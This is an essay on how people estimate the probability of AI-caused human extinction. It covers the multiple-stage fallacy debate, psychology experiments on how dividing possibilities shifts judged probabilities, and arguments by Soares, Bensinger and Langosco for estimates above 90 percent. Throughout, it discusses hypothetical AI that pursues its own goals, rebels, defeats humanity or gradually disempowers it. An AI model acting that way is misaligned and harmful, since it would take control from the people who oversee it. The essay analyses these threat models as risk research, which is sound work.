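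Harms suggests merging the two routes into one with a 91 percent chance of success, which leaves the product unchanged. But 91 percent is a bold claim about an unsolved problem, and a reader is more likely to ask for evidence for it than for two separate claims of 70 percent.

He also objects to a remark in the review about taking the "outside view" on each step, which means judging by how such things usually turn out without going into the details. Suppose we ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 if it survived 2026, and so on for a century. We know nothing in particular about 2093, so 99 percent might seem a sensible figure for that year and for every other. Then

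1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

and we have a 63 percent chance of extinction, from a figure that sounded reassuring.

We wrongly treated 2093 as if it were like 2026. A world that had lived with superintelligence for 67 years would know a great deal about how to do it. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the chance of extinction over the century would be 18 percent. The error makes doom look too likely here but too unlikely in the review, so nobody can assume in advance which way a long chain will bias the estimate.

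The other complaint is that the list leaves out some paths. People could use an obedient AI to commit mass murder. AI could also gradually outcompete humans, or force them to give up more and more of what makes them human to keep up, without ever trying to seize power. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives misuse and other such disasters an 8 percent chance, about three times the total from his chain.

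Harms is less careful when he attacks the 60 percent estimate for a shutdown. He lists five things that have to happen: the AI is scary, people notice, they band together to stop it, they win, and they ban it more or less permanently. Then he quotes the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80 percent each come to only about one in three. This is the kind of multiple-stage argument he has been criticising. People who have united against a dangerous AI are presumably more likely to win, and after winning they would be keener to keep it banned, so the later steps may be much more than 80 percent likely. He is right that a lot has to happen for a shutdown, but his list doesn't show that the probability is one in three.

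### In defence of multiplying

A LessWrong commenter has jokingly named a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", which is the belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. The rule always holds, so if the answer is wrong, either at least one of the numbers is wrong or the outcome doesn't require all the stages. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky described both mistakes correctly, but that many people remembered only the name "multiple stage fallacy".

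The same commenter gave an example of imagining the earlier stages. Suppose an AI developer has fixed three problems, one after another, each only after it arose. The developer failed to prevent all three, which should lower our hopes that it will prevent the fourth, even though we might take the repairs as a good sign. If the fourth is the first that can kill people, repairing it afterwards won't help. A developer that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence.

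Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends the method from the point of view of someone accused of misusing it. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze him after death and somebody would one day revive him by scanning his brain and running it on a computer. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman answered him point by point:

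- He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed.
- He knew of no other path worth including. He put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body at under 0.1 percent, because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.
- His first version did contain too many vague categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He had corrected this in a second version, and Yudkowsky still objected.
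- He had no wish for a low answer. He had decided beforehand how high the probability must be for him to sign up, and he would have done so if the total had passed that level.

Kaufman admits one real weakness, which is that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. A reader who sided with Yudkowsky on this, but otherwise thought Kaufman had a point, explained how it could affect his estimate. Kaufman thought it unlikely that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If he was, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be better at reviving people, so nearly all the later risks should fall. Kaufman had tried to allow for things like this, for instance by assuming that computers would be very cheap by the time anyone could run a brain on one, but his list had about 30 steps and nobody can think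 through every combination.

Kaufman still prefers multiplying the stages to guessing the total, because it makes people think about each step and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take and how much can go wrong. He points to businesses that predict what fraction of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating what fraction will get through each step and multiplying, which works much better than guessing the final rate.

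Multiplication works here, but the shop doesn't face the difficult part, which is imagining that the earlier stages have already happened and then estimating the next one. It can count how many of the people who put an item in their basket go on to pay, and because those people have already got through the earlier steps, the rate is already conditional. Nobody can make such a count for civilisations whose first attempt at alignment has failed, so we have to imagine what would happen to them.

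A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting competitions, recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. That is one person's memory, not a comparison of results, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method. Forecasters in such competitions learn the answers within months or a few years, so they can check whether the probabilities they give to stages tend to be too low, which they can't do for extinction.

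Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay disliked the word "fallacy". It can mean that dividing an event into stages is a mistake, or only that people often make certain mistakes when they do it. Someone who confuses the two meanings can dismiss an estimate for having many stages, without saying which number is wrong. These readers thought Yudkowsky had dismissed Kaufman's estimate this way, since he gave no details. Harms does better because he says which reasons Bentham's Bulldog used twice and which paths are missing.

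### When is the charge justified?

The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) tries to explain why staged estimates might come out too low even when people know the rules. Its author was about 75 percent confident of being right. The author had often read that experience proves such estimates are too low, but had found no good evidence of it. The post plays down paths that the stages leave out, arguing that an AI takeover would probably involve all the listed stages anyway. The more serious problem, it argues, is that people underestimate how much each stage should change their view of the next.

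One reason is that the same general belief affects several stages. Someone who expects AI's abilities to improve in sudden jumps will think alignment is hard, because the jumps leave no time for testing, and will also think a takeover is likely to succeed, because nobody will be ready for it. If alignment does turn out to be hard, that is some evidence for the jumps and therefore for a successful takeover. But when people imagine a single fact being different, they rarely revise the general beliefs that led them to expect the opposite.

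The author's other reason applies even if the stages have nothing in common. Suppose a trader bets against the market price of Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. The losses are evidence that market prices are more accurate than the trader's judgment, so on Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the price of Boeing, however good the reasons seem and however little Boeing has to do with the other three companies.

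Bentham's Bulldog is in a similar position at the end of his list. By then, ordinary training and better methods have both failed, and nobody has shut the AI down, so the pessimists have been right three times where he was wrong. He should therefore give more weight than he does now to their opinion about whether AI could defeat humanity, even if none of the three failures is direct evidence on that question.

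A commenter under the post went further and claimed that any estimate with six or more stages has at least a 90 percent chance of being severely too low. The commenter supposed that a good forecaster has a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the others, and multiplied these to get an 8 percent chance of underestimating none of them. This calculation is itself a six-stage estimate made of middling numbers, so the commenter's claim applies to it too. It also ignores that an overestimate at one stage can offset an underestimate at another.

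### How much the correction could change

We can calculate the most that better conditioning could do to the 2.6 percent. Suppose the failure of ordinary training would be such bad news that every later route became hopeless. Better methods, a shutdown and human resistance would then all have no chance. Only the first two figures would remain:

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

So the total could rise to 27 percent, more than ten times the blogger's answer. It can't go higher this way, because the 70 percent for ordinary training depends on only one earlier failure, that people have built the AI. Adding his 8 percent for other disasters would bring the total to at most 35 percent.

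The charge can therefore seriously weaken a claim that the risk is under 3 percent, but it can't support an estimate above 90 percent. For that, a pessimist has to challenge the 70 percent directly, with evidence about what training does to an AI, and also dispute the 10 percent chance that nobody builds such AI. Harms argues about training at length and calls it the disagreement he has least hope of resolving.

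Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build a superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Restated this way, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe in only 2.9 percent of the futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who puts doom below 5 percent in those futures is overconfident or uninformed. But he also insists that doom from misuse counts the same as doom from a mistake. If we include the other disasters, and assume that they too happen only if somebody builds a superintelligence, Bentham's Bulldog's figure is between 9 and 12 percent, above Harms's 5 percent threshold.

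Using only two stages has a disadvantage too. "It might turn out fine" covers easy alignment, difficult alignment and AI that never outcompetes us, and someone who gives a single number for all three may have forgotten one of them.

### Several dangers need several chains

One chain of stages can't describe several different disasters, even if all its conditional probabilities are correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates AI that pursues the wrong goals from harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. These dangers require different conditions. An AI that takes over must be able to act largely on its own, but a terrorist could do enormous harm with an AI that has hardly any independence.

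Suppose a takeover requires AI that is capable enough (80 percent), that acts on goals of its own (50 percent), and that people fail to stop (20 percent). Its probability is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08

or 8 percent. Suppose extinction through misuse requires the same capability (80 percent), a group that tries to kill everyone (20 percent), and defences that fail (30 percent), which comes to 4.8 percent. The chance that at least one of these disasters happens is between 8 and 12.8 percent, depending on how much they overlap. Someone who put all five conditions into a single chain would get

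0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0048

or about half a percent. This is the probability of a world that meets the conditions for both disasters at once, which nobody had asked about.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this kind of chain. It could begin without an accident or an attack, as people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. A list of stages that starts with an AI trying to seize power would miss this. *Multiple stages of fallacy* allows for one such exception, in which humanity loses control to a large system of AIs that are each aligned.

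These objections don't rule out using stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides each path into steps, from the first failure to the loss of any chance of recovery, and requires separate evidence for every step, but it does not combine all the paths into a single product of probabilities.

### A test for staged estimates

A reader who meets a staged estimate, from either side, can check it with five questions:

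1. What kind of world does the last number assume? Describe it in a sentence. If it would astonish the forecaster, find out who would have expected it, and what those people think would happen next.
2. Would anyone defend the merged figure? Combine neighbouring stages and see whether the result still sounds reasonable. Two alignment routes at 70 percent become one at 91.
3. Could the outcome happen without one of the stages? If so, the product leaves out part of the probability, and the other path needs its own calculation.
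4. What would each stage need for the opposite conclusion? For five stages and a total of 90 percent, the answer is about 98 percent each. Look for evidence that this is too high, since sounding overconfident doesn't make a number wrong.
5. Does the conclusion survive the worst case? Let the first failure ruin every later hope and calculate again. For Bentham's Bulldog the answer goes from about one chance in 40 to about one in four, so his low figure doesn't survive, but his rejection of 90 percent does.

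## Do people judge divided possibilities reliably?

People judge a whole differently from its parts, so merging two stages of an estimate can change how reasonable it sounds. The critics' argument requires people to judge each alternative to extinction separately and add up the results. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with questions about cars, weather and causes of death.

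### Forgetting what isn't on the list

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch.

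People who saw the full tree gave 39 percent to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism together, and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Leaving out the branches doesn't make those faults less likely, so this group should have given "all other problems" about 46.8 percent, but they gave it only 14 percent. Most of the missing probability went to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

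Professional mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. People also gave a cause more weight when it was shown as two branches instead of one, but adding detail to a branch made little difference.

So anyone who lists a few ways humanity could survive and then adds "anything else" will probably give "anything else" too low a probability. A forecaster who puts extinction at 95 percent needs a very low figure for unlisted ways to survive in order to stay above 90, and that figure deserves distrust if it is a quick guess. But people who list disasters will probably underestimate the unlisted ones too. Also, the researchers in the car experiment knew what was missing from the list, whereas nobody knows how much a list about superintelligence leaves out.

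### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Psychologists call it unpacking when someone replaces a general description of an event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

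P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A1 and A2 are separate cases that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

So unpacking A tends to raise its probability, and unpacking B tends to lower it.

They tested this by asking 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Some students estimated the probability that a person who had recently died had died of natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease (22 percent), cancer (18 percent) and other natural causes (33 percent). The researchers did the same with unnatural causes, which they split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

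| Cause of death | Judged as a whole | Sum of three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% |

More than 90 percent of American deaths have natural causes, so unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Students who judged natural causes as a whole had presumably forgotten some diseases, while those who judged homicide by itself greatly overestimated its probability. The effect was smaller when students estimated how many of all deaths had each cause, instead of the probability that one person died from it.

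People may take the listing of a case as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had students write down the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The students couldn't take a digit from their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

An experiment by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) comes closest to the critics' procedure. They described a 67-year-old man with chest pain to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor for the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent that he would die in hospital, 26 percent that he would go home but die within a year, 55 percent that he would live between one and ten years, and 69 percent that he would live more than ten years. Exactly one of the four outcomes had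 to happen, but the averages total 164 percent.

Later experiments complicate the theory, which implies that when there are only two cases, their judged probabilities add up to 100 percent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported totals both above and below 100 percent in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a possibility into untypical examples can even lower its judged probability, so a critic who illustrates survival with a rescue by aliens may make survival seem less likely.

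### Drift towards equal shares

In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that the wording of a question can by itself affect how people divide the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two cases, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Both questions describe the same event, but people's probability estimates moved towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second. They were applying something like the principle of indifference to whichever cases the question brought to mind.

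In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the experiments online with 603 Americans. One group answered questions worded to suggest two cases, and the other answered questions about the same events worded to suggest more than two. The table gives each group's average answer.

| Event | Two cases | More cases | Equal shares would give |
|---|---|---|---|
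| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 50% and 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 27.7% | 25.1% | 50% and 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 | 19.8% | 18.0% | 50% and 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 50% and 71% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 50% and 10% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference could easily be due to chance and the lacrosse result depends on the statistical test. The effects were also weaker than in the original studies. In the job applicant question, participants read part of a recommendation letter and knew that 10 of 100 people would get offers. Even the group whose wording suggested one in ten answered 47.5 percent on average, so the letter evidently influenced them much more than the wording.

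One of the original experiments failed to replicate. People chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if one company's shares rose the most that day. In the 2003 experiment, 23 percent took the gamble with the two-case wording and 11 percent with the other wording. Ding and Feldman found no sign of an effect, with 21 and 24 percent taking it. Their participants knew the payments were imaginary, whereas some of the original participants received real money, so the experiments aren't quite the same. Still, wording may change the numbers people state more reliably than it changes what they do, and P(doom) is nearly always just a stated number.

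The five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found the same drift toward equal shares, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The drift was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state probabilities. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. If so, we should expect a strong drift on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

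The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses this as a weighted average. In simplified form, with n cases,

stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × probability supported by the evidence

where w is the weight on equal shares. If we apply the formula to the table, w is about 4 percent for IBM, 15 percent for the hottest Sunday, 31 percent for the job offer and 47 percent for the weekday question. Any single value of w is therefore a guess.

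Suppose it is 30 percent, and a forecaster's evidence supports a 95 percent probability of extinction. Asked to choose between extinction and survival, the forecaster would say

0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815

or 81.5 percent. If the list has one case of extinction and five of survival, the first term shrinks to 0.3 × 1/6 and the answer is 71.5 percent. A list of 45 extinctions and five survivals would produce a total of 93.5 percent for extinction. The forecaster has the same evidence each time.

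### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the main exercise asked the experts to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The three ratings had to add up to 10.

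In separate exercises, Tetlock asked experts to think through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Planners use such exercises to make people less sure of a single future. The experts judged the likelihood of several ways each broad outcome might come about, such as different routes to Quebec leaving Canada. Afterward, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

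The effect was strongest in the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, and weaker in hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the main exercise, but they were quicker to see how each scenario could happen, and they raised its probability without lowering the other probabilities enough. Quebec is still part of Canada, so the scenarios in which it left made their forecasts less accurate.

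This could happen to an open-minded reader of the AI debate who considers a ban, then easy alignment, then a harmless superintelligence, and finds each plausible. The reader may raise the probability of survival each time without noticing that this leaves less probability for the next alternative. If the same reader instead considered an engineered plague, an AI coup and a gradual loss of control, they could become pessimistic in the same way.

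### "All of these" and "at least one of these"

Long before these exercises, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet won if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, with each marble going back in the bag before the next draw. A third required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red. Most people preferred the second bet to the first, and the first to the third. The true chances are

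- one draw from the half-red bag: 50 percent
- seven reds in a row: 0.9^7 ≈ 48 percent
- at least one red in seven: 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52 percent

They had the order backwards. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that everything on a list happens (a conjunction) and underestimate the chance that at least one thing does (a disjunction).

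A critic can use the third bet. If humanity has seven independent routes to survival, each with a 10 percent chance of working, at least one works slightly more than half the time, though a forecaster who looks at the seven small numbers may not realize this. The second bet helps a pessimist, because if survival requires seven independent steps to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, at least one fails slightly more than half the time, even though every step looks safe.

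Specific stories can also seem more likely than general ones. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

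Something similar seems to have happened with AI researchers. The median of 5 percent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came from a question about "future AI advances". For another version, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10 percent. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could destroy us, so the second median should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, and chance may explain part of the gap, but a vivid cause may also have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

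These errors make a whole story seem too likely, whereas Yudkowsky worries that staged estimates make it seem too unlikely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) acknowledges the dangers of long lists of premises but adds that a very short list can hide how much has to happen.

### From 2 percent to one in 30 million

The format of the answer can affect people's estimates far more than the list of cases does. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated threats to humanity over the coming century. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

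In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Since 2 percent is 1 in 50, the stated risk from AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

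We can't tell how much of this came from the 1-in-X format and how much from the examples, because both changed at once. Many people have little intuition for probabilities below 1 percent, and may have answered 2 percent to mean "very unlikely". But the same lack of intuition may lead someone who has just read about lightning to pick a number in the millions.

In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect was surprising. The employee expected a smaller effect among the experts, most of whom already had settled views, and among the superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions), who are used to working with probabilities. In the tournament, the median probability given for AI-caused extinction was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A commenter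 replied that even a much smaller effect would change these figures enormously, and asked for a test on experts.

This experiment doesn't directly undermine a 95 percent estimate of extinction, because a forecaster who gives that number isn't using a percentage to mean "very unlikely". For them, the rare event is survival. Somebody who has just read about lightning and then has to state the chance of survival as 1 in X might give a probability far below 5 percent, so the format doesn't necessarily favour the critics.

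### Why small shares feel wrong

Reading a list of survival routes tends to raise the probability people give to survival, and reading a list of ways to die tends to raise the probability they give to extinction. With support theory we can calculate an example. Suppose extinction has a support of 9 and survival a support of 1, so that extinction gets 90 percent. A critic unpacks survival into five cases with a support of 0.5 each. Survival now has 2.5, and extinction falls to

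9 / (9 + 2.5) ≈ 0.78

If a pessimist then unpacks extinction and its support also grows by a factor of 2.5, to 22.5, the estimate returns to 90 percent.

The critics' last step relies on the feeling that each alternative deserves more than a very small probability. But people feel that way about nearly any list of alternatives. The doctors' probabilities for the four prognoses added up to 164 percent, so they would have to be cut by more than a third to total 100. Even if 95 percent were a correct estimate of extinction, people who judged the alternatives one by one would probably still want to give them more than 5 percent in total. Their discomfort is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is wrong.

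Listing the alternatives can still help. Someone who says 95 percent without listing any may have forgotten some, as people forgot the ignition when the fault tree left it out. Unpacking made estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones, but we know this only because we can check the estimates against death statistics. We can't tell from the experiments which of these cases extinction by AI resembles.

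### Ways to check an estimate

**Adjusting the estimates to total 100 percent** makes sense only when the cases can't overlap. If someone gives extinction 90 percent and each of five separate alternatives 8 percent, the total is 130. Dividing every estimate by 1.3 lowers extinction to 69 percent, while cutting only the alternatives, to 2 percent each, leaves it at 90. The rules of probability require a lower total but don't determine which estimates to cut. A correct total also doesn't guarantee that the individual estimates are good, because the answers about the car totaled 100 percent whether or not branches were missing.

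A critic who lists five ways to survive should also list about five ways to die, in similar detail. This helps, but judgements about causes of death suggest it may not be enough. Natural and unnatural causes were each divided into three parts. The probabilities given to the parts added up to 1.26 times the probability given to the whole category for natural causes, and 1.66 times for unnatural causes. If we rescale each pair to 100 percent, the share of natural deaths falls from 64 to 58 percent, because the less likely category gained more. For a forecaster who puts extinction above 90 percent, survival is the less likely side, so even a fair pair of lists may push the estimate of extinction down too far.

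**Compare several partitions.** The forecaster can answer once with two cases and again, some days later, with six. Take the answers of 81.5 and 71.5 percent from the earlier example. If the weighted-average model is right, the gap of 10 points is w × (1/2 − 1/6), so w is 0.3, and

(0.815 − 0.3 × 1/2) / 0.7 = 0.95

This recovers the 95 percent that the evidence supported. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction based on the same model and presents preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. The calculation assumes that the forecaster learned nothing from the longer list. If the list included a survival route that the forecaster had overlooked, part of the drop was justified and should remain.

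Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's lower and upper limits also depend on how the possibilities are divided.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback on their accuracy very slowly. But forecasters can practise on questions with known answers, such as causes of death, and see how much their estimates change when one possibility is divided into several.

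## How do forecasters above 90 percent defend their estimate?

Some forecasters accept that the alternatives share less than 10 percent and argue that they deserve no more. Soares, posting as So8res, thinks humanity survives only if many separate things go right together, and that most of them are going badly. He sorts them into three groups:

- The world has to be in a state where AGI can make it safer. An early AGI must be able to do something that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of such a plan and accept it. That organisation also needs time, so it must either be years ahead of its rivals or have cautious rivals who don't rush it. Governments must not blunder in and stop it.
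- Researchers have to solve alignment. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to fix it, do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, and have a central part in how the organisation builds its systems.
- The organisation has to work well inside. The first team to build AGI must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and neither split up nor leak its methods.

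Soares lists conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Multiplying their probabilities could give a very small chance of survival, but he gives no probability for any of them and calls the list a toy model. Readers can see why he expects ruin, but not why he puts its probability above 90 percent rather than at 70 percent.

### A common cause

Soares had warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he expected to hear that he was committing it in reverse, by multiplying three low probabilities as if they were independent. He accepts that they are correlated. If humanity can solve one of these problems, it can probably solve others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances. He also accepts that he can't keep lowering the odds of survival by listing more problems, because he might be wrong about how competent humanity will be.

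He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks humanity is incompetent and that the conditions will therefore tend to fail together. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when, by his account, the American government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that the states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would prompt the world to act, but he points out that the pandemic was a warning too and that no competent response followed. He also thinks a shock can leave people in a stranger state than before. After the 2012 American election, he expected voters' frustration to improve both parties, but the 2016 election disappointed him.

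He suspects that people are most optimistic about the parts of the problem they know least. Engineers know that the technical work is in a bad state but assume that policymakers have the problem under control, while policymakers assume the same about the engineers.

Soares says that his remaining probability comes from three places:

1. He may be wrong about how competent humanity will be in the near future.
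2. His whole model may be badly wrong for some other reason.
3. Humanity may get past every obstacle even though he is right about both, which he gives a "teeny" chance.

He doesn't divide the remaining probability among them, but the first matters most, since he says a rapid rise in humanity's competence about AGI could overturn his whole argument. To keep his estimate above 90 percent, he must give such a rise less than a 10 percent chance if a competent humanity would almost certainly survive. He could give it a chance of nearly 20 percent if a competent humanity would survive only half the time.

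The pandemic is limited evidence for a number that low. The American government mishandled testing but helped pay for vaccines that were ready within a year, so a country can be bad at one part of a problem and good at another. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, makes a similar concession in his MIRI post on the basic reasons for expecting ruin. He doesn't think a long list of conditions is enough by itself to justify a high estimate, because NASA's launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once.

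### Are the conditions really necessary?

Soares admits that some items can replace others. A sufficiently good technical solution might make it unnecessary for the team to work well together or for countries to cooperate. This admission can make a large difference. Suppose each of his three groups has a 20 percent chance, independently of the others. If all three are necessary, survival has a probability of 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that half of the successful technical solutions would be so good that even a careless organisation in a hostile world could use them safely. Survival then has a probability of

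0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.104

or about 10 percent, and ruin falls from 99 percent to just below 90. Soares may think that a solution that good has almost no chance. In that case his estimate depends on that judgement about alignment, and the many ways an organisation can go wrong add little to it.

The first group also assumes that somebody has to use an AGI to stop everyone else. If governments could stop dangerous projects by inspecting data centres, humanity wouldn't need an AGI to do it. A commenter called RAB complained that the model also left out other possibilities, such as AGI being much further away than MIRI thinks or developing slowly enough for people to react.

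Another commenter, titotal, found an unstated premise in Soares's argument. The conditions explain how humanity could end up with a rogue AI, but the AI would cause ruin only if it also defeated us, which Soares seemed to treat as nearly certain. If there is a 95 percent chance that at least one condition fails, and a rogue AI would then have a 95 percent chance of defeating us, ruin is just over 90 percent likely. If the AI would have only a 60 percent chance of defeating us, ruin is 57 percent likely, even with the same chance of a condition failing.

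Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, supplied the missing argument. He argues that evolution never selected people for their ability to do science, and that they are bad at some of the basic operations science requires. Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, while a machine could hold hundreds of mathematical structures in memory and see how they connect. He also points out that professional Go players last beat the best program only about a year after a program first beat a professional. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero played against itself for about three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years.

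He calls Go a strong hint, not a proof. The rules of Go are complete and a computer can easily play millions of games, whereas an AI planning to defeat humanity can't practise by fighting millions of real wars. Go is therefore much better evidence that human ability is not a natural limit than that an early rogue AI would win on its first attempt.

### When uncertainty is bad news

Langosco argues in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* that whether someone can be confident about an outcome they poorly understand depends on what happens by default. He is answering the common objection that nobody understands superintelligence well enough to be 90 percent sure of anything. In what he calls a default-success situation, an accident usually requires several independent failures at once. A plane might crash because the weather was bad, the radio failed and the pilot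 skipped part of the checklist. In a default-failure situation, there are many faults and any one of them is enough to cause failure, as when a programmer fixes the first bug in a new program and the second still crashes it.

Langosco thinks AI researchers' confusion about what they are building is a bad sign, for the same reason that it would be a bad sign in software security. Suppose a company's head of software security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure, and a colleague objects that this could be wrong because nobody fully understands the system. The objection is true, but software that nobody understands is hardly ever secure, so the head of security should worry more.

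Langosco also recalls people who said in February 2020, with about 90 percent confidence, that COVID-19 would be a disaster. The virus was new and they got many of the details wrong, but the disaster didn't depend on those details. This shows that someone can reasonably be very confident about a disaster without a close precedent. But by then doctors had counted cases and deaths from a virus that was already spreading, and nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. Langosco also chose this example knowing how it turned out. Many people feared a disaster from swine flu in 2009, which was much milder than they expected.

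Uncertainty makes Langosco more pessimistic about some questions and more hopeful about others. He doesn't know what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be able to do, and this worries him because a safety plan that assumes particular abilities will probably fail. He expects no government ban or regulation that would delay AI by more than ten years, but he isn't sure, and the chance that he is wrong gives him some hope. His own estimate isn't above 90 percent, though he sketches how someone might start at 99 percent and come down to 90 to allow for mistakes in their model.

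Critics object that calling AI a default-failure situation assumes what the pessimists have to prove. A LessWrong reader of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* couldn't see how to reach default failure without already believing that an accident produces a superintelligence with a random, unfriendly goal. Langosco replied that he hadn't meant to reach that conclusion without a model. Another reader compared superintelligence to a huge bomb made of a chemical that doesn't exist yet. Sceptics doubt that anyone could make or store the chemical, or that it would explode, not that the bomb would be hard to defuse. This uncertainty lowers the risk, even if everything would go wrong once the bomb existed.

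In a discussion with Langosco, titotal listed four things that must happen for doom: somebody develops the AI, it rebels, it defeats us, and it then decides to kill or enslave us all. For a total of 90 percent, each must be about 97 percent likely. Langosco objected that multiplying the probabilities works only if the steps are independent. Titotal explained that each figure assumed the earlier steps had happened, and Langosco then agreed that multiplying was fine.

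Langosco and Titotal still disagree about the steps. Langosco thinks we are almost certain to lose if an AI far more capable than humanity rebels, and he is least sure that anyone will build one in the next 30 years or so. Titotal thinks building one is probably the most likely of the four steps, and that an AI victory is extremely unlikely in the near future. Whether failure is the default depends on who is right about the third step, an AI victory.

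The default outcome can also differ between survival routes. Geoffrey Miller, who commented on the same post, expects attempts at formal worldwide regulation to fail by default, but expects an informal moral stigma against AI to succeed by default. If such a stigma were enough to stop superintelligence, humanity would survive even if several other routes failed.

### Bensinger's five premises

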